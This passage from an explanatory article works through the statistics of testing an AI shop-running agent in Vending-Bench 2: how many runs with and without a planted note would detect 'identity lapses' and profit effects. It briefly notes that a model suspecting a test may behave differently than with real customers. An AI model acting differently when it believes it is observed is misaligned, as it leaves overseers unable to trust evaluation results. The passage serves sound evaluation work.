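With eight runs, the old setup would have about an 81% chance of producing at least six lapses. Six lapses in one cell and none in the other would be enough to tell the two apart, because if both cells had the same rate, all six would fall in the same cell only about 3% of the time.

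Running each of the four cells 19 times with the planted note and 19 times without it would take 152 simulated months, or just under 13 years. Andon Labs already simulates five years for each model on its leaderboard, so the experiment would take about as much simulated time as testing two or three new models. It would cost more if the scripted customers sent many more messages than those in Vending-Bench 2.

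One lapse a month is only a guess based on a single episode. If the true rate were one every 40 months, which phase one doesn't rule out, the test would need 320 runs in each cell to detect even the complete elimination of lapses. A sensible first step would be to run the old model with the old tools. If 20 runs produced no identity lapse, either lapses are rarer than one a month or the simulation lacks whatever triggered the original one.

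Detecting an interaction in profit would also take about twice as many runs per cell as detecting an equally large difference between two cells, because an interaction combines the averages of four cells instead of two.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in a real shop, so Anthropic would still need to check the results in an office with real customers. Backlund told Latent Space that Andon Labs had explored different setups for its agents "too little" and that he wanted to try many more.
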